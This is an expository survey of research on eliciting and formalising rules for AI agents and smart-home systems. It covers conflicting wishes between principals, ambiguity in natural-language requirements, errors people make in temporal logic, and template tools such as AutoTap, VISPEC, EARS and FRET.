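In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) tested a chat assistant for smart-home reminders. In the first study, 40 participants wrote 233 reminders, such as one to take food out of the microwave if they forgot it. The assistant collected what to remember and when, and could also ask about dates and repetition. Requests were often underspecified. After the researchers revised the system, its accuracy rose from 45.5% in the first study to 76.7% in a second study with 10 new participants. The size of the gain is uncertain because the second group was small and the available sensors and activity labels had also changed.

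This assistant fills in missing details that its designers foresaw. That is useful because many omissions are of this kind, but an assistant that asks only "what" and "when" will not discover that someone else in the house objects to the reminder.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems*, looked for whole missing rules. They used data from IFTTT, a service where people write "if this, then that" rules for connected devices, and three experts annotated 292 test cases. No householders took part. Language-model agents received an incomplete set of rules, inferred the user's goal, and proposed rules to complete the set.

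On the hardest cases, the system supplied about 70% of the missing rules, compared with 27% for the best of six alternatives, but about 40% of the rules it generated were irrelevant. On the easiest cases, it supplied 83% of the missing rules, and 13% of the rules it generated were irrelevant. One component used expert-written templates for safety and similar needs, such as sounding an alarm when there is a fire. Without this component, the system supplied 19% of the missing rules on medium-difficulty cases, down from 73%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a good checklist, which a human interviewer could also use.

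The 70% measures agreement with experts about what a user needs, which may differ from what the user wants. Tests with simulated customers have a similar limit. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) uses software to play the customer so that students can practise interviewing. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (2022), a person played the customer after studying about 50 written requirements, and tried to stick to them. With a fixed brief, researchers can count what an interviewer missed, but the count leaves out tacit knowledge, which nobody has yet put into words.

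### Suggestions that shape the answer

An interviewer who suggests missing rules may record their own wishes instead of the interviewee's. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a householder has written a rule that turns on the cooling above 24°C. The system infers that the householder wants the room between 18°C and 24°C, and adds a rule for heating. The system came up with the 18°C limit, but it sounds reasonable, so a busy person would probably accept it, even one who prefers to sleep in a cold room.

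Human interviewers do this too. *LLMREI* (2025), which proposes automating requirements interviews with language models, warns that analysts may unconsciously favour information that fits what they already know. Bano and colleagues mention a related risk, that an analyst who knows the subject may come to believe she knows the answers better than the customer does.

Some suggestions are needed, because otherwise nobody would raise matters like the lift's certification, but it matters more that they come after people have described what they want. For *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them*, Mattioli and Paternò asked 34 students to describe home automations they would like. The students had a week and wrote each one in their own words before putting it into a template, so that the template would not affect their thinking. Mattioli and Paternò acknowledge that the examples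 they had shown beforehand may still have influenced the results.

An interviewer, human or machine, can do the same by asking open questions first and making suggestions last. Each suggestion should be a choice between two outcomes: "It is 16°C in the bedroom at night. Should the heating come on, or stay off?" Choosing takes more thought than agreeing to a proposed rule. The record should also show whether each rule came from the person's own account, an answer to a question, or a suggestion they accepted. One or two pointless suggestions are worth including as a test. If the person accepts those too, their other acceptances are weak evidence of what they want.

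### When principals disagree

The patient in the earlier example wants her care assistant to tell the family nothing without her permission, but her daughter wants to know about every missed dose. An interviewer might write "inform the family when appropriate", and both women might agree to it. But that wording leaves open the one point on which they differ, which is whether the assistant should report a missed dose without the patient's permission. Whoever turns the sentence into logic will have to decide this, perhaps without noticing.

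Written separately, the two wishes are:

- the patient: G(¬permission → ¬tell)
- the daughter: G(missed dose → F tell)

An agent can satisfy both as long as the patient takes her medicine or gives permission. If she misses a dose and never gives permission, the agent has to break one of them.

When people disagree about a number, asking for their reasons can lead to a better rule than splitting the difference. Suppose one owner of the shop wants a refund limit of $200 because of worries about fraud, and the other wants $1,000 so that managers spend less time on approvals. A $600 limit would let through many fraudulent refunds and still interrupt the managers. Once both owners have given their reasons, they might prefer a low limit for new customers and a high one for long-standing customers.

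It is therefore better to interview people separately, since a patient may not speak freely in front of her daughter, and to keep both versions. A record of the disagreement could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient's wish and reason | "Nothing to my family unless I say so." She wants to manage her own illness. |
| Daughter's wish and reason | "Tell me whenever she misses a tablet." Missed tablets put her mother in hospital last year. |
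| Where they differ | A missed dose with no permission on record |
| Who decides | The patient, as long as she is able to make her own decisions |
| Decision | After two missed doses in a row, the assistant tells the nurse. It does not tell the daughter. |
| Remaining objection | The daughter still wants to know. They will discuss it again in June. |

The entry about who decides is the most important, and logic cannot supply it because it may depend on the law, a contract or the patient's health. If this is still unsettled when the assistant starts work, the assistant needs a temporary rule, preferably one whose effects people can reverse. Telling the daughter cannot be undone, while staying silent leaves the option of telling her later. But a missed dose could do harm overnight, so silence is not necessarily safe, and telling a nurse may be better than either. A solver can find conflicts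 like this one, but only if the interviewer has written down both wishes.

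## Finding sentences that can be read in more than one way

Once everyone has written down what they want, someone has to translate the sentences into formulas. A formula has exactly one reading, so when a sentence has more than one plausible reading, the translator has to choose between them.

### Four readings of the refund rule

The shop owner wrote, "The agent must not refund more than $200 until a manager has approved." A sensible person could read this in at least four ways. In the formulas below, "large" means the agent makes a single refund of more than $200, "approved" means a manager approves something, and "over" means a refund takes a customer's total above $200.

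| | Reading | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| a | Each large refund needs its own approval | For every large refund r: ¬paid(r) W approved(r) |
| b | One approval unlocks all later large refunds | ¬large W approved |
| c | As b, but an approval must eventually come | ¬large U approved |
| d | The limit applies to a customer's total | ¬over W approved |

The verb "approved" has no object, so the manager might be approving one particular refund (a) or large refunds in general (b). "More than $200" could describe one payment or a running total. "Until" may suggest that an approval will eventually come, or only that large refunds require one.

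Three short traces are enough to tell the readings apart:

| Trace | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approves once, then the agent refunds $250 to one customer and $250 to another | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The agent answers questions all day, with no refunds and no approvals | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| The agent refunds $150 to a customer and later another $150 to the same customer, then a manager approves | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |

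(Without the approval at the end, the third trace would break c as well.)

The owner doesn't need to see a formula to say which of these would be acceptable. An owner who worries about fraud may well object to the first and the third. In that case none of the four formulas is right, and the owner wants a fifth rule that requires every refund that takes a customer's total above $200 to have its own approval.

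Reading b is the most dangerous to choose by mistake. Any agent that satisfies a, c or d also satisfies b, so b is the easiest to prove. It is also close to a literal translation of the sentence. But if a manager approves one refund on the agent's first morning, the agent can pay any amount to anybody from then on without violating the formula. Choosing c by mistake would do less damage, because no agent can force an approval, so the proof would fail and somebody would have to recheck the formula. In general, a reading that is too lax can go unnoticed until it costs money, because it tends not to cause the visible trouble that an overly strict one does.

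### Words that change the formula

Several kinds of ambiguity can change a formal rule in this way.

| Kind | Sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "Never cancel an order without asking me" | A customer's purchase | The shop's own order from a supplier |
| Scope of "all" and "not" | "Do not leave all the windows open at night" | At least one window must be shut | Every window must be shut |
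| Scope of "only" | "Only message the nurse after a missed dose" | The nurse gets no messages at other times | After a missed dose, nobody else gets a message |
| Pronoun | "If the daughter visits the patient, remind her about the tablets" | Remind the daughter | Remind the patient |
| Vagueness | "Answer complaints within a reasonable time" | An hour | Three days |
| Time words | "Turn the heating off when a window is open" | Once, at the moment the window opens | Keep it off for as long as the window is open |

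In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, Ribeiro (2016) points out that English speakers usually put "only" before the verb, whatever they mean it to modify, so its scope (the part of the sentence it applies to) can be unclear. Ribeiro also warns about "if so" and "if not", which work like pronouns but refer to a whole condition. Suppose the owner writes: "If the refund is under $200, pay it if the customer has a receipt. If not, ask a manager." A customer wants $50 back and has no receipt. The agent should ask a manager if "if not" refers to the receipt, but the rule doesn't cover this customer if it refers to the $200 limit.

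Vagueness is slightly different, because there is no short list of readings to choose from and somebody has to supply a number. It is also common. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) reports vague wording in 58 of a sample of 102 requirements from one software project, and scope ambiguity in only 9.

If the heating rule describes a state, its temporal logic formula is G(window open → heating off), and the heating must stay off until the window is shut. If it describes an event, the heating goes off when the window opens, but somebody can turn it on again a minute later. In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023) studied how people without programming experience express this difference. Eleven Italian speakers, mostly students and recent graduates, built a rule for each of 24 everyday situations, such as keeping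 an umbrella open in the rain or closing a window before the rain comes in. They chose from five conjunctions and three verb forms, and explained their choices aloud.

Participants associated "as soon as" with an instant and "while" with something that lasts. "If" and "when", the words that most home automation products use, could mean either. One participant first explained that "when" meant the moment somebody starts talking, but later said that "when it rains" meant something that goes on for a while. "As long as" also suggested duration, but it made people think about the end too. Some assumed that the action would then be undone, so that noise cancellation would go off once the dog stopped barking. A formula doesn't include this reversal unless somebody adds it. The study is small, covers one language, and did not measure how often people's rules went wrong, but its advice to use "as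 soon as" for events and "while" for states is easy to follow.

### Ambiguity that nobody notices

Grammar alone allows many readings of a sentence, nearly all of which people dismiss without effort. De Bruijn and Dekkers ran their 102 requirements through a program that lists up to 50 possible grammatical structures for a Dutch sentence. It found an average of 33 structures per requirement, and only one requirement had a single structure. De Bruijn and Dekkers adopt the terms of Chantree and colleagues, who call an ambiguity innocuous if everyone settles on the same reading and nocuous if they don't.

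A nocuous ambiguity does little harm if somebody notices it, because they can ask. It does more harm when each reader sees only one reading and assumes it is the only one, which Ribeiro calls subconscious disambiguation. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement in this way without knowing it. For example, a manager could take the refund rule to have reading a while a programmer takes it to have reading b, and both could agree that the rule is clear.

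Knowing about ambiguous constructions only partly helps writers avoid them. Ribeiro admits to using some of these constructions in the thesis itself, despite trying not to.

### How much harm ambiguity does in practice

It seems obvious that ambiguous requirements must cause software to fail, but researchers who looked for the damage found surprisingly little.

De Bruijn and Dekkers studied a Dutch data-processing system that was estimated to take 10,000 hours of work and took more than 40,000. The customer cancelled it in 2009, after independent testers found over 100 serious problems. The contractor blamed ambiguous requirements. Three experienced professionals from outside the project each wrote down what they thought 102 sampled requirements meant. They agreed on only 36, had two different readings of 41, and had three readings of the remaining 25.

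The researchers then traced the causes of 40 of the serious problems, including the five that looked most likely to involve ambiguity, and found only one that did. The requirement said that batch processing should finish in a "reasonable" time, and the contractor spent about 550 hours making it faster, roughly 2% of the budget overrun. In 27 cases the contractor accepted that the software was wrong. The researchers looked more closely at 13 of those and found no written requirement for 9. On this project, missing requirements caused more trouble than ambiguous ones.

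Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (2013), which studied a successful project with 205 requirements. According to Ribeiro's summary, ambiguity caused 3 of the 100 defects they examined, and all three were cheap to fix.

Ribeiro objects that both teams examined random samples, which could easily miss a rare but very expensive ambiguity. Ribeiro therefore searched three complete specifications, 277 pages in all, for the types of ambiguity that people are least likely to notice, such as misplaced "only" and unclear pronouns, and found 18. Ribeiro then met with each project's chief requirements engineer to discuss the ones most likely to cause damage, but there was time for only four. The engineers had not noticed any of the four, but they reported that in each case the whole team had understood the sentence in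 the same way, so the ambiguity had done no harm.

Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, accept that this supports the earlier results. They conclude that serious discussion of requirements leads everybody to the same reading, even of sentences whose ambiguity nobody has noticed. They still think searching for the types of ambiguity that go unnoticed could be worth the modest effort.

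Even if a third of such ambiguities caused damage, a sample of only four would include no harmful ones about 20% of the time. All three specifications also came from one company with a good reputation for this kind of work, and the evidence that each team agreed is its chief engineer's word. Still, three groups of researchers looked for expensive ambiguities and found none, even though one group studied a failed project whose contractor was sure they were there. I think this is fairly good evidence that ambiguity is a manageable problem for teams that talk to each other.

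### When nobody can ask

These projects coped with unclear requirements largely by talking. The contractor on the Dutch project knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and held workshops, budgeted at 180 hours, to clarify them with the customer. Ribeiro's engineers had discussed their requirements continually and knew how the business worked.

An experiment with a traffic law gives some idea of what happens without such conversations. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and three colleagues asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would issue speeding tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks, the speed data from one commuter's Toyota Prius, and a file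 of the speed limits along the route.

One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?* that the "letter of the law" group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, while the "intent of the law" group issued one. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the number across all the programs ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

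The gap between 498 and 1 shows how many decisions a simple law leaves to the programmer, although it also reflects the different instructions the researchers gave those two groups. A police officer stops a speeding driver once, but a sensor that takes a reading every second records ten minutes of speeding as 600 readings. The law does not specify whether that is one offence or 600. The difference between an event and a state matters here too, even though the rule has exact numbers for both the speed and the limit. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, which mattered because the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set correctly.

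The researchers then asked the student programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. Almost all said no, though Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one who said yes, as long as she could build in an exception for herself. So most of the students had written rules they did not endorse. The researchers recommended that whoever has the authority to make such a rule also write a software specification for it and test the result thoroughly.

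A language model that turns a rule into logic in a few seconds is in much the same position as these students. It has the text but cannot call a meeting to clarify it, and unless someone designed it to ask questions, it picks one reading and translates that. The formula then goes straight to the prover, without the months of development and testing in which a human team might have discovered a misunderstanding.

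There are two reasons to be less worried about ambiguity. A model trained on a vast amount of writing about business may well infer that a manager's approval normally covers one refund, and it can ask questions, as Chan and colleagues' reminder assistant did. Ribeiro's teams also relied on shared background knowledge, often without realising it. But some of that knowledge was specific to their company, and a model has no information about this shop's habits unless somebody describes them.

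De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that their contractor coped well because the requirements were obviously bad, and that a better-looking document would have prompted fewer questions. A formula looks very precise, so it could also give people false confidence and lead them to ask fewer questions. In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) list ambiguity first among the challenges in using language models to formalise requirements, and call for people to stay involved. In their early experiments, an author trained in formal methods checked every specification that a model produced. A shop owner has no such expert, so it makes sense to resolve as much ambiguity as possible while the rule is still in English.

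### Finding and fixing ambiguous sentences

The most direct method is **independent double reading**, in which two or more people separately write down what they think a rule means and then compare. If they seem to disagree, each has to describe a case in which their reading would lead to a different result. Otherwise people can waste time on differences of wording. In the Dutch study, the three reviewers were convinced that they disagreed about a requirement on changing a process's start and end dates, but it is hard to see how they would have built anything different.

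The reviewers each spent two and a half days working separately, plus half a day together, for a total of about 40 person-minutes per requirement. That would take too long for many large systems but is reasonable for ten rules about refunds. The readers should have different backgrounds. De Bruijn and Dekkers noticed that their reviewers agreed about some vague technical terms only because they all worked in IT. For the shop, one reader could be someone who handles complaints and the other someone from outside.

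**Checklists** help readers notice ambiguous sentences they would otherwise miss. *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications* (Tjong, 2008) lists warning words, including "all", "any", "or", "unless", "if", "only", "it" and "they", along with plural nouns. Most sentences with these words are harmless. In Ribeiro's three specifications, only 18 of about 3,000 warning words of this sort led to a real ambiguity of the types in question. Applying such a list to a long document would be tedious, but it takes a few minutes on a single page of rules.

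Software can do some of the searching. Researchers describe **automatic detectors** by their recall, the share of ambiguous sentences that the tool finds, and their precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Ribeiro collects figures for several tools from before the era of large language models:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A tool by Gleich and colleagues | 86% | 95% |
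| Tjong's tool, which aimed to miss nothing | 80% | Not reported |
| A method by Ferrari and colleagues for ambiguity that depends on context | 63% | 51% |

The figures come from different documents and different types of ambiguity, so they don't show which tool is best. In a specification with 50 ambiguous sentences, a tool with the last row's scores would find about 32 of them, miss 18, and raise about 30 false alarms. A tool with the first row's scores would still miss 7. Ribeiro concludes that people still need to read the whole document if a missed ambiguity could be disastrous, as in medicine or banking. For a short set of rules, a detector is mainly useful as an extra check alongside human reading.

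A **glossary** fixes the meaning of a word in every rule that uses it. The shop's might record two decisions from the obstacle analysis:

- *Refund*: anything of value that the agent gives a customer because of a complaint, including store credit and replacement goods.
- *Approved*: a manager has entered this order number and this amount in the approvals log.

The second entry rules out reading b because it supplies the missing object of "approved". The first entry does not settle whether the limit applies to one refund or to a total. That depends on the phrase "more than $200", so settling it requires changing the rule itself. A glossary also does not help with pronouns or the scope of "only".

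Rewriting an ambiguous sentence usually gets readers to agree on what it means, but they can agree on a meaning its author didn't intend. De Bruijn and Dekkers took five long requirements that their reviewers had understood differently and rewrote them using published rules for avoiding ambiguity. This took half a day and increased their average length from 25 words to 46, mostly by splitting them into shorter sentences. The reviewers then agreed on four of the five. But nobody checked the new versions with the customer, and removing the ambiguity had meant requiring a particular solution where the customer had left the choice open.

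For this reason the author has to choose between the readings, and the best way to find out is with **clarifying questions** about particular cases. "Did you mean weak until or strong until?" is useless to a shop owner, and "Is this rule clear?" invites a yes. The following questions, based on the earlier traces, are easier to answer:

- "A manager approved a $250 refund on Monday. On Tuesday a different customer asks for $250. Should the agent pay, or ask again?"
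- "The agent gave a customer $150 last week. The same customer now wants another $150. Should the agent pay?"
- "If the answer is no, how long would the customer have to wait before the count starts again?"

The last question shows that choosing a reading can expose another gap, since a limit on a customer's total makes little sense without a time period. It is enough to ask about ambiguities where two readings would lead the agent to act differently in a plausible situation, starting with those where a wrong guess would do the most harm. If the owner answers "it depends", they haven't decided what they want, and better wording won't help until they do.

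## Letting people write rules in templates and restricted languages

Once the owner has chosen a reading of the refund rule, somebody has to write it in a form that a prover accepts. The owner could learn temporal logic and write the formula, or fill in a template, which is a fixed sentence with blanks, paired with a formula. Restricted languages are a compromise that looks like English but allows only certain kinds of sentence.

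### When people write the logic themselves

The most widely used version, linear temporal logic (LTL), has few operators but may be harder to learn than it looks. Two researchers at Brown University began to suspect this at a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) later studied how people misunderstand LTL, in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, which gave the team a list of likely misunderstandings. A year later, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions based on the most revealing ones from the first round. Then 29 researchers, mostly from formal verification, answered nine questions each. Finally, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud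 as they worked, so that the team could distinguish slips from misunderstandings.

People did three tasks: deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, putting a formula into English, and turning an English sentence into a formula. They did fairly well at judging traces, where about 11% of 728 answers showed a misunderstanding, and worst at writing formulas.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found the same order of difficulty in later groups. The first three rows below come from the 2022 study and the rest from the 2024 one.

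| Participants | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when putting a formula into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 31 embedded-systems students with a textbook but no lecture | 66% | 48% |
| 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% |
| 22 and 18 students on a course about self-programming agents | 21% and 25% | 16% and 16% |
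| 24 people from a research symposium on temporal logic | 34% | 20% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium researchers were also short of time. But every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and a principal would have to write them. Unlike the shop owner, even the least prepared participants had a textbook and a technical education. They still got two formulas in three wrong, and an untrained person would presumably do no better.

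The questions were not hard. Most concerned a panel with three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The wrong answers fell into a few types, which the table below illustrates. The table uses one new operator, X, where X p means p holds at the next step.

| Mistaken belief | What the person means | What they write | What the formula really requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | The heating is off whenever the window is open | window open → heating off | Nothing after the first step |
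| "Eventually" picks out the first occurrence | The red light is on exactly once | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red goes off for good at some point, but may flash many times before that |
| "And" means "and then" | At some point the customer logs in, and the record opens next | F(login ∧ open) | Both happen at the same step |
| "Until" allows an endless wait | No record opens before a login, which may never come | ¬open U login | Somebody must log in |
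| "Until" ends whatever came before it | The motor runs until the robot arrives, then stops | on U arrived | The motor may keep running after arrival |

(The symbol ∧ means "and". The motor example comes from Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, whose own formula for the sentence requires the motor to be off on arrival.)

The most common error was leaving out or misplacing "always", which accounted for about a third of the 57 students' wrong formulas. The mistake about "eventually" is more worrying because experts make it too. Four of the researchers' answers contained it, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. Few people would guess the correct formula for "exactly once", which is (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

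The errors also appeared among users of an online tutor that the same group built. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 people gave 2,261 answers, and 23% were wrong, even though the questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no. Misunderstanding "always" was again the most common problem.

An agent's plan ends, but standard LTL describes traces that go on forever, which further complicates rules for AI agents. Suppose an agent must follow every reminder with another one the next day. On an endless trace, it can obey by continuing to send reminders, but on a finite trace the last reminder always breaks the rule, so it can obey only by sending none. Seven answers in the 2024 study were wrong about this in a similar formula about lights.

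None of these participants had a tool that could show them what their formulas allowed, and some would probably have caught their mistakes with one. But a prover alone doesn't protect against such mistakes, because the proof succeeds if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

### Stating a property instead of a procedure

Most smart-home products use trigger-action rules, such as "IF it begins to rain, THEN close the window". These are easy to write, but they describe what a device should do at a certain moment, and people often care about something that should stay true. AutoTap, a system built by Zhang and colleagues (2019), lets people state that lasting condition, called a property, and then writes the rules for them.

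Take somebody who wants the window closed whenever it is raining. In LTL, this property is G(raining → window closed). The weather is either wet or dry and the window is either open or closed, which gives four situations, and only one of them, an open window in the rain, breaks the property. A home can get into that situation in two ways:

1. The window is open, and it begins to rain.
2. It is already raining, and the window opens.

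The rule "IF it begins to rain, THEN close the window" only covers rain that starts while the window is open. If it is already raining when somebody opens the window, or when another rule opens it at noon to air the room, nothing closes it again. AutoTap finds every way the window could end up open in the rain and writes a rule to close it in each case. Here it writes two rules: one closes an open window when rain starts, and the other closes any window that opens during rain.

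The software treats the window as something it can close and the rain as something it can't control. It must also leave all other behaviour unchanged, because otherwise it could satisfy the property by never letting the window open. The two rules still violate the formula briefly, while the window closes, but AutoTap ignores such moments.

So the person only has to get one sentence right, because the software works out the cases. But the sentence may not settle everything the person cares about. In one of AutoTap's test tasks, a robot vacuum gets stuck on the curtain's drawstring when the curtain is open. The property "the vacuum is never on while the curtain is open" prevents this, but does not specify whether to close the curtain or stop the vacuum. When AutoTap has a choice, it avoids undoing whatever has just happened. If the vacuum starts while the curtain is open, AutoTap closes the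 curtain, even though the person may want it open.

### Which properties people ask for

To find out which sentences their templates should cover, Zhang and colleagues recruited people in the US online who had smart devices at home, and 71 gave usable answers. About a quarter had a degree or job in computing or technology. They were asked to imagine a house with 27 smart devices and to write ten statements about it in their own words, preferably five things that should always be true and five that should never be true. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw four examples first.

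Seven templates covered about 99% of the statements.

| Template | A participant's example | Share without examples | Share with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | "Smart refrigerator should always be on" | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| One event | "My thermostat should never go above 75 degrees" | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| One state, with a duration | "My smart lights should stay on for at least 30 seconds each time" | 0.9% | 7.5% |
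| Several states together | "Never run the washing machine and the dish washer at the same time" | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A state that depends on another state | "The stove should always be off if no one is home" | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| An event that depends on a state | "My smart window should never be opened while the AC is on" | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event that depends on another event | "My smart door lock should always lock after I come in" | 5.3% | 13.8% |

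The 99% figure probably overestimates how often templates like these would be enough. The researchers derived the templates from the same statements, and they had asked people for things that should always or never be true, which is the form the templates take. Someone who was asked only "what do you want from your home?" might have written that it should feel welcoming. The two people who sorted the statements also agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

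Among people who had not seen examples, 65% of the statements had no conditions, compared with 29% among people who had. Events that depend on a state rose from 26.3% to 40.7% with examples. Since the researchers assigned people at random, the examples very likely caused these differences.

The examples may have reminded people of wishes they already had but hadn't thought to mention or hadn't known they could express, such as turning the stove off when nobody is home. Or people may have copied the form of the examples to complete a paid task. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody asked the participants later which statements they still wanted. In either case, a menu of templates also works as a set of examples, so its designer influences what people ask for. This is a good reason to follow Mattioli and Paternò's order and collect wishes in people's own words before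 showing them a template.

### How often people choose the right property

For the second study, Zhang and colleagues recruited 81 people online, whether or not they owned a smart device, and excluded three for nonsensical answers. After a short tutorial, each of the remaining 78 used either a trigger-action interface or AutoTap's templates, which they filled in by choosing devices, states and events from drop-down lists, without typing. Each person worked on 7 tasks drawn at random from a set of 14. The researchers worded the task descriptions, such as the story of the vacuum and the drawstring, to avoid giving away the right template.

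People who used the templates succeeded more often than those who wrote trigger-action rules on all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five. It was largest when a correct solution needed several rules. On the vacuum task, more than 55% of the people who used templates succeeded, while fewer than 5% of the others wrote both of the rules they needed. When one rule was enough, as in keeping a room from getting too hot, the two groups did about equally well.

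The results are less impressive in absolute terms. The template group's success rate was about 58% (158 correct answers out of 273 tasks), assuming it contained half the participants. The tasks also favoured templates, because the researchers based the tasks on wishes from the first study. Participants did not find the templates easier to use. They gave the templates an average of 63.2 on a standard usability scale and the trigger-action interface 70.4, although this difference could be due to chance.

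Two tasks were very hard even with templates. One required two properties or six trigger-action rules, and every participant missed some of the cases. The other was to delay vacuuming while guests were in the house. Most people prevented the vacuum from running during the visit but forgot to make it start afterward. A better template wouldn't have helped much, because what they wrote was correct but incomplete. An interviewer looks for the same kind of gap by asking what must happen however busy the shop is.

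Once the correct answers were in logical form, AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158. It failed on one that required the oven door both to close and to lock when a certain person entered the kitchen, because it could not perform two actions at once. Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, also combined properties that affected the same devices in seven scenarios. AutoTap either satisfied all the properties or reported that no set of rules could. The weak point in this system was therefore turning a person's wish into a property.

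### Drawing a rule

A picture may be clearer than a sentence for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. In VISPEC, the user answers a series of questions and sees the rule as a graph. For the rule that engine speed must stay below 4,000 revolutions per minute for 36 seconds, the graph has a line at 4,000, a shaded period of 36 seconds, and a curve that stays under the line. Users can make one rule depend on another by nesting one graph inside another, and the tool translates the result into a version of temporal logic with time limits.

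Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015) tested VISPEC on 20 students, most of them engineers with little or no experience of requirements, and 10 industry engineers who had such experience. After a 90-second tutorial, each person had up to 45 minutes to turn ten English sentences about cars into formal rules. Experts in logic graded the results from 1 to 5. The students averaged 4.43 and the industry engineers 4.76.

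Only a 5 means that the formula is right, so these averages do not show that people usually wrote correct formulas. Both 3 and 4 mean the formula is wrong, but automatic tools could help to repair a 4, and an expert could easily correct a 3. Hoxha and colleagues counted an average above 3 as evidence that people could define requirements accurately. This is reasonable if an expert will check the work, but a shop owner has no such expert. The study also had no comparison group that wrote formulas by hand. The researchers relied on informal experience for their claim that untrained people could not do so.

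Even so, it is remarkable how much people learned from a 90-second tutorial. The hardest task shows where they had trouble. It is easy to confuse with a sentence from earlier in the list:

- **Task 7:** If the car goes over 80 at some point in the first 40 seconds, then the engine speed must be over 4,000 for the next 30 seconds.
- **Task 9:** At some point in the first 40 seconds, the car must go over 80, and the engine speed must then be over 4,000 for the next 30 seconds.

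A car that never exceeds 80 satisfies the first rule and breaks the second. In VISPEC, the two rules differed in whether a thick black box surrounded the two graphs, and the researchers concluded both the box and the tutorial needed improvement. They also found no correlation between the time people spent on a task and their accuracy, which may mean people did not realise when they had made a mistake.

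### Patterns, EARS and FRET

Engineers used templates long before householders did. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published the best-known collection, a set of specification patterns for users of automatic verification tools, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). Each pattern combines a kind of requirement with a scope, the part of a system's run in which the requirement applies. For example, "response" means one thing always leads to another, "precedence" means one thing can happen only after another, and "absence" means something never happens. The scope can be the whole run or only the time between two events, such as the opening and closing of a complaint.

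In 2009, Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce introduced EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. It is a small set of sentence forms in which "when" introduces an event, "while" introduces a state, and "if … then" introduces something unwanted. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is free software from NASA. Its users write requirements in a restricted English with fixed slots for the scope, condition, component, timing and response, and the tool translates them into formulas.

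| Form | Example | What the author gets |
|---|---|---|
| Specification pattern (response, whole run) | "A request for a large refund always leads to a message to a manager" | G(request → F message) |
| EARS | "When a customer requests a large refund, the agent shall ask a manager" | A clearer sentence, which somebody still has to formalise |
| FRET | "When large_refund_requested the agent shall within 1 hour satisfy manager_asked" | A formula with a deadline, which the tool writes |

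The evidence for the patterns is good, but it comes from studying documents rather than people. The property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications* reports that the team asked users of verification tools for examples in the spring of 1998 and collected more from published work. The team eventually gathered more than 600 specifications, and over 94% were instances of a pattern. Over 70% either required something to hold throughout or required a response to an event. But verification specialists had written these rules, so the survey couldn't include rules that people wanted but gave up on writing.

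*Events in Property Patterns*, a paper that extends the collection, says that patterns enable non-experts to read and write formal specifications. That is plausible, but anyone picking a pattern from a catalogue still has to know that the rule is a precedence rather than a response. EARS and FRET grew out of aerospace engineering, and their track record comes mainly from case studies in which engineers rewrote technical requirements. Such studies can show that the forms are expressive enough, but they are weak evidence that someone who has never seen a requirements document, such as a shop owner, could use them.

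Familiar words can also give people false confidence. Some students in the 2022 LTL study used a language in which "after" took one condition and referred to the next step, so "after red" meant "red at the next step". Several students wrote "red after not red", as in ordinary English. The software treated the space between two conditions as "and", so it accepted this as a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the board that oversees Alloy, the tool the language was based on, and the board agreed to make such formulas an error.

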